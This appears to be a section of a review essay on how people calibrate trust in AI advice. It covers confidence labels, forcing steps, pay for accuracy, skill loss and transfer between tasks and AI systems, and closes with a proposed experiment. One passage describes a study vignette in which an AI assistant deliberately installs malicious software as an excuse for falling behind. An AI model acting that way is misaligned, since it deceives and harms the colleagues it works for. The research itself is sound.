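A confidence label, unlike a general warning, can vary from one answer to the next, so it can help people decide which answers to reject. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

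The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Across all 20, its confidence label was a good guide on eight (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), misleading on seven (high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one), and medium on five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with good labels and by 2 points on puzzles with misleading ones.

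Fregosi and colleagues describe this as a comparison between well-calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but every participant saw both kinds of label, mixed together, without being told which to believe. The high and low labels were accurate on eight puzzles and misleading on seven, so overall they were hardly better than chance. The experiment therefore shows how far people follow a label, but it doesn't show how a group using a well-calibrated AI would compare with a group using a miscalibrated one.

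Participants relied heavily on the advice. Fregosi and colleagues scored two mistakes: giving up a right answer for wrong advice and keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. A score of 1 means the mistake was as common as the correct response.

| Mistake | Advice labelled high confidence | Advice labelled low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.46 | 0.14 |
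| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.53 | 5.96 |

A low-confidence label protected people from wrong advice but also led them to ignore most of the right advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants could sense when a label was misleading, because they rated advice with misleading labels as less useful (2.09 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.21). But the difference is small, and people generally rated confident advice as more useful (2.48, compared with 1.87 for low confidence).

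The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the good and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone. Some puzzles may have left more room for improvement.

A good label can save users from finding errors themselves, but someone who simply follows it will be only as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as the label is. As earlier sections explained, real language models' confidence scores are a fairly weak guide, and people can learn to correct a misleading score if they get feedback. Developers can also express confidence in words. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the wording of a model's explanations matched its internal confidence.

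Accurate confidence labels may not always produce the best decisions. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. Overstating confidence could help people who too often reject good advice, but the puzzle experiment shows the risk when the advice is wrong.

### Making people think before they accept

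Cognitive forcing makes users complete a step before they can go on, to stop them from accepting an answer by reflex. For example, they may have to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, such steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the steps that worked best.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, tested whether forcing steps would also help people who write with AI. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions on topics such as parental leave and travel, using a company document and an AI's suggested reply. Four of the suggestions were wrong. On half of the tasks, participants had to write their own reply first, had to read the document first, or saw the passages most similar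 to the AI's reply highlighted, depending on their group.

Replies met an average of 5.8 out of six quality criteria when the AI's suggestion was right and 4.3 when it was wrong. The forcing steps did not detectably reduce this gap. Participants were already selective, using text from 92% of the right suggestions and 13% of the wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 2.5, which may be too high. Correct replies written from the document would often resemble correct suggestions, so the raters may have counted some of them as use of the AI.

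Some people writing with AI also kept their own correct reply and added the AI's wrong one, a mistake that can't occur in experiments where people only accept or reject the AI's answer. For example, when a customer asked about booking a hotel for a personal trip, one reply said that a corporate credit card was fine and then explained how to book with a personal card. Requiring people to write first gives them a correct answer to keep, but they may still leave the wrong one in.

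People in the write-first group also seemed to use the AI more on tasks where they did not have to write first. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that these participants were making up for the extra effort. The evidence is weak, because the group's rate of use on those tasks (61%) was not significantly higher than the highlighting group's (42%).

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared different forcing questions in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed AI-written drafts for five tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews, and saw the AI's plan for each draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group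 did both, and a fourth answered no extra questions.

People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered what might go wrong missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no extra questions. The experiment therefore suggests that some forcing questions are better than others, but it doesn't show that any of them is better than having none. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they found fault with the error-free drafts, so there was no sign that looking for assumptions made people suspicious of everything.

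A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed both unadjusted results. It indicated that looking for assumptions more than halved the odds of giving accurate feedback, and that people were more accurate on drafts with errors. This analysis is hard to interpret. The statistical model may have been predicting inaccurate feedback, which would support the assumptions question, but the study describes it as predicting accurate feedback. Dropouts also left 45 people in the assumptions group and 60 in the group without questions, so those who finished the assumptions version may have been unusually patient.

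Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, but it did not detectably reduce over-reliance. A company that chose its forcing questions by user satisfaction could easily choose ones that don't reduce over-reliance.

### Paying for accuracy

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that paying people for accuracy raised it only from 9% to 16% when they had access to a usually wrong AI, compared with 27% for people without AI. The results come from five experiments with 3,132 participants, described in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The effort of checking and the lack of consequences for mistakes may therefore be only part of why people accept wrong answers.

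Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all the questions wrong. In the three experiments that tested payment, participants eligible for it earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining.

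| How participants got AI advice | Correct with AI, unpaid → paid | Declined with AI, unpaid → paid | Declined without AI, unpaid → paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 17% → 21% |
| On request, with reminders of the payment | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 32% → 41% |
| Automatically, with reminders of the payment | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 35% → 39% |

The 9% and 16% in the news report match the averages of the three experiments. Payment also made people ask for advice less often. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. But payment did not come close to restoring their willingness to decline questions. In that experiment, paid participants with AI answered about 76% of the questions wrongly and lost an average of about 6 cents per question, though they would have lost nothing by declining every question.

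AI advice also made people much surer of themselves. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Paying people who had AI did not detectably lower their confidence.

Marcoccia and colleagues chose an AI that gave bad advice so that nobody could explain reliance on it as sensible delegation. Because participants saw almost no correct advice, any greater reluctance to follow the AI would have raised their accuracy. The experiments therefore cannot show whether payment made participants better at recognising errors or just more suspicious.

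Participants who were used to stronger models may also have had good reason to trust the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three such models, including GPT-5.5, and these often answered correctly, although all three failed the hardest one. Payment gives people a reason to look for errors, but they may still not know enough to find them.

### What remains without the aid

An aid can improve decisions by teaching people to judge for themselves or by doing the judging for them. Researchers can tell which has happened only by testing people without the aid. Fregosi, Ghosh, Marcoccia and their colleagues did not run such a test. Ashktorab and colleagues gave people tasks with and without the forcing steps, but in random order, so they did not measure what people had learned by the end. The white blood cell experiment described earlier did test people without the aid. A cautious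 display left them better calibrated but hardly better at telling the cells apart.

In an MIT study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) asked 67 people to judge whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. In each of three phases over four weeks, participants judged four items, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. The chatbot searched the web for evidence and tried to persuade people who were wrong. Participants then judged new items without help.

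Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21%, but by week 4, participants' accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than in week 0. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports the drop as 15 percentage points and adds that about a quarter of participants felt they were improving.

The fall may not mean that people became worse at recognising fake news. Participants also judged items unaided at the start of each phase, before talking to the chatbot, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. They may instead have made less effort just after getting help, or the later items may have been harder. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so we don't know how accuracy would have changed over a month without it.

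An earlier experiment by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), found no decline. The accuracy of 80 people rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot's help and returned to 60% on new items without it. People did not learn to judge news better in either study, but only the longer one suggests that they got worse.

Both studies measured how well people judged the news, not how well they judged the AI. In the longer study, the researchers removed the items the chatbot had misclassified before showing the rest to participants, who therefore had little reason to doubt it. The results still matter for trust calibration because people need some knowledge of a subject to catch an AI's mistakes. People who let an aid do the judging and stop practising may become less able to notice when it fails.

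Some aids may teach better than others. MIT News reports that people tended to do better alone later if the chatbot had asked guiding questions rather than supplied answers. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these styles, and people who were keen to learn may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions. Guiding questions also sometimes slowed people's progress during the conversation, so a developer who measured only immediate accuracy could choose the style that teaches less. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which explanations comparing the AI's choice with a plausible alternative in some cases helped people learn without lowering their immediate accuracy.

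## Whether calibration carries over to other tasks and other AI systems

Most people who learn to judge an AI on one kind of question will soon ask it something else or switch to another AI. How well they judge the new answers depends on what they learned. Three things could carry over:

- A level of belief, such as "this chatbot is right about four times in five". On a new task or system, it makes people readier or more reluctant to accept every answer, right or wrong.
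- Knowledge of a system's particular errors, such as a tendency to invent references. It helps with another system only if that system makes the same errors, and an update can make it out of date.
- A procedure for testing and checking answers, such as opening the cited source or starting with questions one can already answer.

Calibration would be a general skill only if it rested on a procedure for checking answers, because checking can reveal which answers are wrong even on an unfamiliar system. Suppose a user's check catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. If they check everything, their d′, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, is about 2.5. If they check one answer in four and accept the rest, they accept 99% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.4. Neither figure depends on how often the AI is wrong, so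 the user would do equally well with any AI whose errors the check can catch. A belief about the AI's accuracy still helps the user decide how often checking is worth the effort.

Most experiments so far have measured the carry-over of belief.

### One AI and three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults work with one simulated AI on three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The AI was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in random order.

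Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and gave a new estimate. Because they chose before seeing the AI's answer, the experiment measures what they believed about the AI's accuracy on a task, not whether they could spot a wrong answer.

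Participants who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry expectations from task to task. Some of this link may only reflect temperament, since an optimist will give high estimates on every task. People who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started with beliefs 8.4 points higher, and those who rated their AI literacy higher also started out more optimistic. Other analyses in the paper help to separate temperament from experience:

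| What differs by 10 points | Difference in starting belief on the next task |
|---|---|
| Final belief on the previous task, across all participants | 4.3 points |
| The same, allowing for some people being more optimistic in general | 3.0 points |
| The same, comparing each person only with themselves | 0.4 points (not significant) |
| The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.9 points |

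Almost no carry-over remains when each person is compared only with themselves, but this analysis probably underestimates it because it uses only two changes of task per person. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high estimate will also tend to finish it with a high one, which makes their starting estimate on the next task look low by comparison.

The AI's actual accuracy gives the best evidence of cause and effect, because the task people had just done was chosen at random. The estimate implies that people who had just seen the AI get 90% of the picture questions right began the next task with expectations about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right. Experience with one task therefore affected expectations about the next, although the tasks differed in other ways besides the AI's accuracy.

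Five points is a small effect for such a large difference in performance. One reason is that people's beliefs lagged behind the evidence even within a task. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require:

ideal change = (outcome − ideal belief so far) ÷ (*n* + *t*)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *t* is the number of answers seen so far. The term *n* measures how firmly the person held their starting belief, as if it came from *n* earlier answers. If someone starts at 70%, *n* is 9 and the AI's first answer is wrong, their belief should fall by 0.70 ÷ 10, or 7 points. Participants' beliefs moved about half as far as they should have under the formula (52% in the main analysis and 47% to 49% in the others). After ten answers, three of them right, this person's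 belief should have fallen to 49%, but if it moved half as far, it would be about 59%.

Biswas and colleagues worked out *n* by asking participants how far one right or wrong answer would change their minds. People therefore changed their minds less than their predictions implied, which is not quite the same as ignoring evidence. Careless or inconsistent predictions would also lower the estimate below 100%, so people may have learned somewhat faster than it suggests.

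People's beliefs about the AI affected whether they let it answer. A belief 10 points higher raised the odds by about 21%, while self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues call belief the stronger influence, but the difference between the two effects is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

### When a belief should carry over

Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would completely reset their beliefs about an AI's accuracy between unrelated tasks. That is correct only if accuracy on one task gives no information about accuracy on another. If AIs that do well on one task usually do well on others, a rational user should carry over some of what they believed.

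Suppose that chatbots are right 80% of the time on average when they translate and 50% of the time when they plan travel. Their accuracy varies by the same amount on both tasks, and *r* is the correlation between the two. A user who has learned how well one chatbot translates can then estimate how well it plans travel:

best estimate for travel = 50 + *r* × (accuracy in translation − 80)

| Chatbot's accuracy in translation | Best estimate for travel if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.3 | If *r* = 0.7 |
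|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 53% | 57% |

A complete reset is right only when *r* is zero. When *r* is 0.7, a user who has found the chatbot 90% accurate in translation should expect 57% in travel planning. Resetting to 50% would be 7 points too low, while expecting 90% again would be 33 points too high. The user has to allow for the difficulty of the new task as well as the quality of the chatbot.

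Real language models' abilities do seem to be correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which 591 models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. By that standard, participants who carried over 3 or 4 points in every 10 carried over too little.

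The right amount is probably lower for most users, though. These studies compare models of very different quality. Someone choosing among a few leading models, all generally good, would learn less from a model's performance on one task about its performance on another. Some pairs of abilities may also be nearly unrelated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test had a correlation of only 0.04, although that figure may come from as few as five models.

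People seem to expect an AI to perform more evenly across topics than a person would. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and to estimate how an AI or another person would score on the same questions. Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right out of 12 than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics.

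Expectations like these can mislead people about individual questions. In an experiment from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people saw how a person or a language model had answered one question and predicted whether the same person or model would get another right. When they predicted a right answer, they were correct more often about people than about models. The models in both studies are now old, but the problem could persist in better models if they still fail at things that look easy.

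The sensible amount of carry-over in Biswas and colleagues' experiment is hard to determine because the researchers set the AI's accuracy on each task. Participants could not have known that an AI that was excellent with pictures would be poor at grammar. Once the analysis adjusted for their earlier beliefs, their starting expectations for the three tasks were within about 3 points of each other. If they made a mistake, it was to expect the AI to be about equally accurate on tasks where its accuracy differed greatly.

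### Errors on one kind of question

People make some distinction between the kinds of question an AI gets wrong. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

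The AI was normally right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For some participants, it then gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence before returning to normal. These errors made participants more cautious. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for those who had seen no such errors. The errors also made them worse at judging whether the AI was right. They judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%, even though the AI's later confidence was as informative as before.

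Another version of the game mixed trivia and mathematics questions and put the confident errors in only one of the two types. Participants' bets fell by 0.94 cents on the type with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the drop carried over to the type without them.

The bets measure how certain people were of their own judgement, not whether they expected the AI to be right. Someone who was sure the AI was wrong could say so and bet 10 cents. Errors in mathematics seem to have made people less sure what the AI's confidence meant on trivia questions too. This worry was reasonable because the same system produced both scores, but it cost them money in this game.

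If people expect an AI to find the same things hard as a person does, a failure on an easy task should reduce their reliance on it more than a failure on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

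| | Average bid |
|---|---|
| Saw one failure in ten | 27 cents |
| Saw three failures | 24 cents |
| Saw five failures | 21 cents |
| Saw failures on easy diagrams | 23 cents |
| Saw failures on hard diagrams | 25 cents |

More failures led to lower bids, but failures on easy diagrams did not lower them significantly more than failures on hard ones. The difference was small and precisely estimated, so a large effect is unlikely in this setting. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of failure were equally easy to notice. Participants may not have minded an unusual pattern of errors as long as they could see what it was.

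The bids also responded weakly to the evidence. For someone who cares only about the expected payment, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success and a bid of 21 cents implies 42%. The tool's visible success rate fell 40 points between those groups, from 90% to 50%, while the implied belief fell only 12 points. People may have bid less than they expected to win because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write a good prompt, so the two drops are not strictly comparable. The averages also combine easy and hard diagrams, so they do not show whether people learned which diagrams to avoid.

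### From one AI to another

A person who hears that one AI has failed may also expect less of others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures in government services. Participants in one study read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose hours of home care fell from 56 a week to 32 after a recalculation. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Three other studies followed the same plan:

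| Service that failed | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 people representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Detection of benefit fraud | 202 people with technology training or jobs | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

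Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. In the study of unemployment benefits, participants rated the similarity of algorithms at 5.60 out of 7 and the similarity of people doing the same job at 4.46. These ratings statistically accounted for most of the difference in expected failure. In a further study, the effect disappeared when participants read that the algorithms had little in common.

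In the unemployment study, participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised from the failure as much as those who scored low. The test measured knowledge directly, unlike the self-ratings in most AI-literacy research, so the result is useful evidence that general knowledge alone does not stop people from treating AIs as interchangeable.

An important gap in these four studies is that nobody rated an algorithm without first reading about a failure. Participants may already have thought algorithms more error-prone than humans, in which case the story did not cause the whole difference. The study of unemployment benefits partly addresses this, because all participants were told that 35% to 40% of such calculations were inaccurate. The effect also disappeared when participants read information that made algorithms seem dissimilar. This is stronger evidence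 that the story had an influence, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted despite that information.

Whether people are wrong to generalise from one AI system to another depends on how similar the systems are. Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. But two chatbots may run on the same underlying model, in which case a failure in one is good evidence about the other.

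In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) looked for the same effect in people using several algorithms for different tasks. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together, which would make them less willing to use any AI system, even one unlike the system that failed.

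Moral judgements carry over in a similar way. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had participants read about an assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software in the approved way. This harmless version gives the experiments a baseline, which the studies of government services lacked. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants, or AIs and humans in general, were to act immorally.

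| Group that participants rated | After harmless behaviour | After the misdeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (study 1, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (study 1) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (study 2, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One assistant's misdeed lowered people's opinion of other assistants, with no significant difference between human and AI assistants. In the second study, where the assistant had a name and participants judged much broader groups, only their opinion of AIs got worse. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but even after the misdeed, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to act immorally. Their views about AI were less firm than their views about humanity, which one story could not change.

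In these experiments, bad news about one AI could lower people's expectations of others, which would make them more reluctant to accept any AI's answers. Nobody judged whether a particular answer was right, so the experiments provide no evidence that people also become better at choosing which answers to reject.

For a master's thesis, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, Kaur (2023) surveyed 455 volunteers, recruited mainly through social media, about their trust in ChatGPT and other AI tools. Those who trusted ChatGPT one point more on a five-point scale trusted other AI tools 0.6 points more. The survey cannot show that experience with ChatGPT caused this, because someone who likes technology would rate both highly.

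Kaur also gave participants four questions from a business-school admission test, with advice from ChatGPT that was right on two of them. Those who knew ChatGPT better scored slightly higher for appropriate reliance on the advice, but familiarity explained only about 3% of the variation and had no detectable link with over-reliance or under-reliance. Participants earned points just for asking for advice, so frequent users could have scored higher by asking more often. Because the test used only ChatGPT's advice, it could not show whether experience with ChatGPT would help participants judge another tool.

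### What research on learning suggests

Psychologists have studied transfer of learning for more than a century and have often disagreed about how common it is. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), argued that much of the disagreement came from using the word "transfer" for very different things. They proposed describing any test of transfer by how far it is from the training in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and form (such as writing or speech). Under their scheme, a study that finds transfer over a short distance doesn't contradict one that finds none over a longer distance.

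By this standard, the experiments on trust have tested transfer between similar situations. Biswas and colleagues' participants switched subjects but stayed at the same screen, with the same AI, for the same payment. A worker who takes a course in March and asks an unfamiliar chatbot a tax question in June faces a different subject, place, time, purpose and tool.

Barnett and Ceci also distinguish skills by what people have to remember. Carrying out a procedure when asked is easier than noticing, without being told, that the situation calls for it. This matters for checking AI output because a fluent wrong answer gives little sign that it needs checking. Someone may know how to compare a claim with its source and still not think to do it.

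The closest precedent for teaching calibration is research on people's confidence in their own answers. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people estimate the probability that their answers were right, in 11 sessions of 200 estimates each, with detailed feedback after every session. Participants' calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. A second experiment, with only three sessions, produced the same pattern.

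These people were judging themselves, not an AI, so the results are only a guide. They suggest that a short course may achieve as much as a long one, and that success on the trained task is weak evidence of success on others. People may also have improved quickly because they made a simple adjustment, such as lowering every estimate a little. That would help on another task only if they were overconfident there too.

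Research on automation also suggests that calibration may not carry over even from one kind of error to another in the same system. In the spacecraft simulation described earlier, experiencing missed alarms did not protect students against a false diagnosis from the same system, though a general habit of checking should have.

A more hopeful possibility is that people learn general procedures when they practise on varied material and understand why the procedures work. The French pupils practised in subjects other than the one they were tested on, but Clerc and colleagues leave retention and transfer to new tasks for future work.

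### An experiment that would test transfer

No experiment described here trained people on one AI and later tested whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones on another. Two experiments from 2026 come closest. Clerc and colleagues taught pupils a checking procedure and tested it on new problems two days later, but they mainly measured how pupils handled prompts. Biswas and colleagues followed people across tasks in random orders, but they taught no procedure, and people had to choose whether to rely on an answer before seeing it.

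A decisive experiment would combine the strengths of both. Researchers would:

1. Test how well each person answers questions on the relevant subjects without AI.
2. Assign people at random to practise checking one tool's answers on one task, to study that tool's typical errors, to read a general warning about AI, or to take an unrelated lesson. The lessons would all last equally long.
3. Wait about a month, without sending reminders.
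4. Ask people how accurate they expect an unfamiliar tool to be, then have them accept or reject its answers on a task they have not practised. Some answers would be right and others wrong, and people could check them as they normally would.
5. Repeat the test with the original tool and task, the original tool on the new task, and the new tool on the original task.
6. Calculate discrimination (d′) and general reluctance (c) separately for each combination, and record which answers people checked.

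Half of the participants would train on one tool and use the other in the final test, and the rest would do the reverse. Otherwise, a group might do well only because the second tool's errors were easier to spot. Testing all four combinations of tool and task would also show where learning failed to carry over. For example, if people did well with the new tool on the original task but not with the original tool on the new task, they would have learned something about the task.

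The separate scores would show what had carried over:

| What people learned | Original tool and task | New tool and new task |
|---|---|---|
| To expect less of AI | c rises, d′ does not change | c rises, d′ does not change |
| One tool's particular errors | d′ rises | d′ changes little unless the new tool makes similar errors |
| A general checking procedure | d′ rises | d′ rises |

Researchers could not distinguish the first row from the last if they counted only the wrong answers people accepted. They would also repeat the test without AI at the end, to check whether people had only learned more about the subject.

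The experiment would need to be larger than most in this field. Suppose training raised d′ on the new tool by 0.25, the same difference as for prompts in the French trial. Suppose also that each person judged 20 right and 20 wrong answers, and that people's true d′ varied with a standard deviation of 0.5. Researchers would then need about 110 people per group at the final test for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With four groups and a quarter of participants dropping out during the month, they would have to recruit nearly 600.

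Making half of the answers wrong would exaggerate how often a good model fails. A realistic error rate would make the test much longer, because a tool that is right 95% of the time has to give 400 answers to produce 20 wrong ones. A compromise would be 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, split over two sittings. Every group would see the same mixture, so comparisons between groups would still be fair.

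Just before the final test, researchers could also remind a random half of each group to use what they had learned. If trained participants improved only when reminded, they would still know the procedure but not think to use it, and a prompt inside the tool might be enough to make the training useful. If the reminder made no difference and d′ stayed low, they would probably have forgotten the procedure or been unable to adapt it.

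The researchers would need to save both tools' answers before the training began, because a developer might update either tool during the month.
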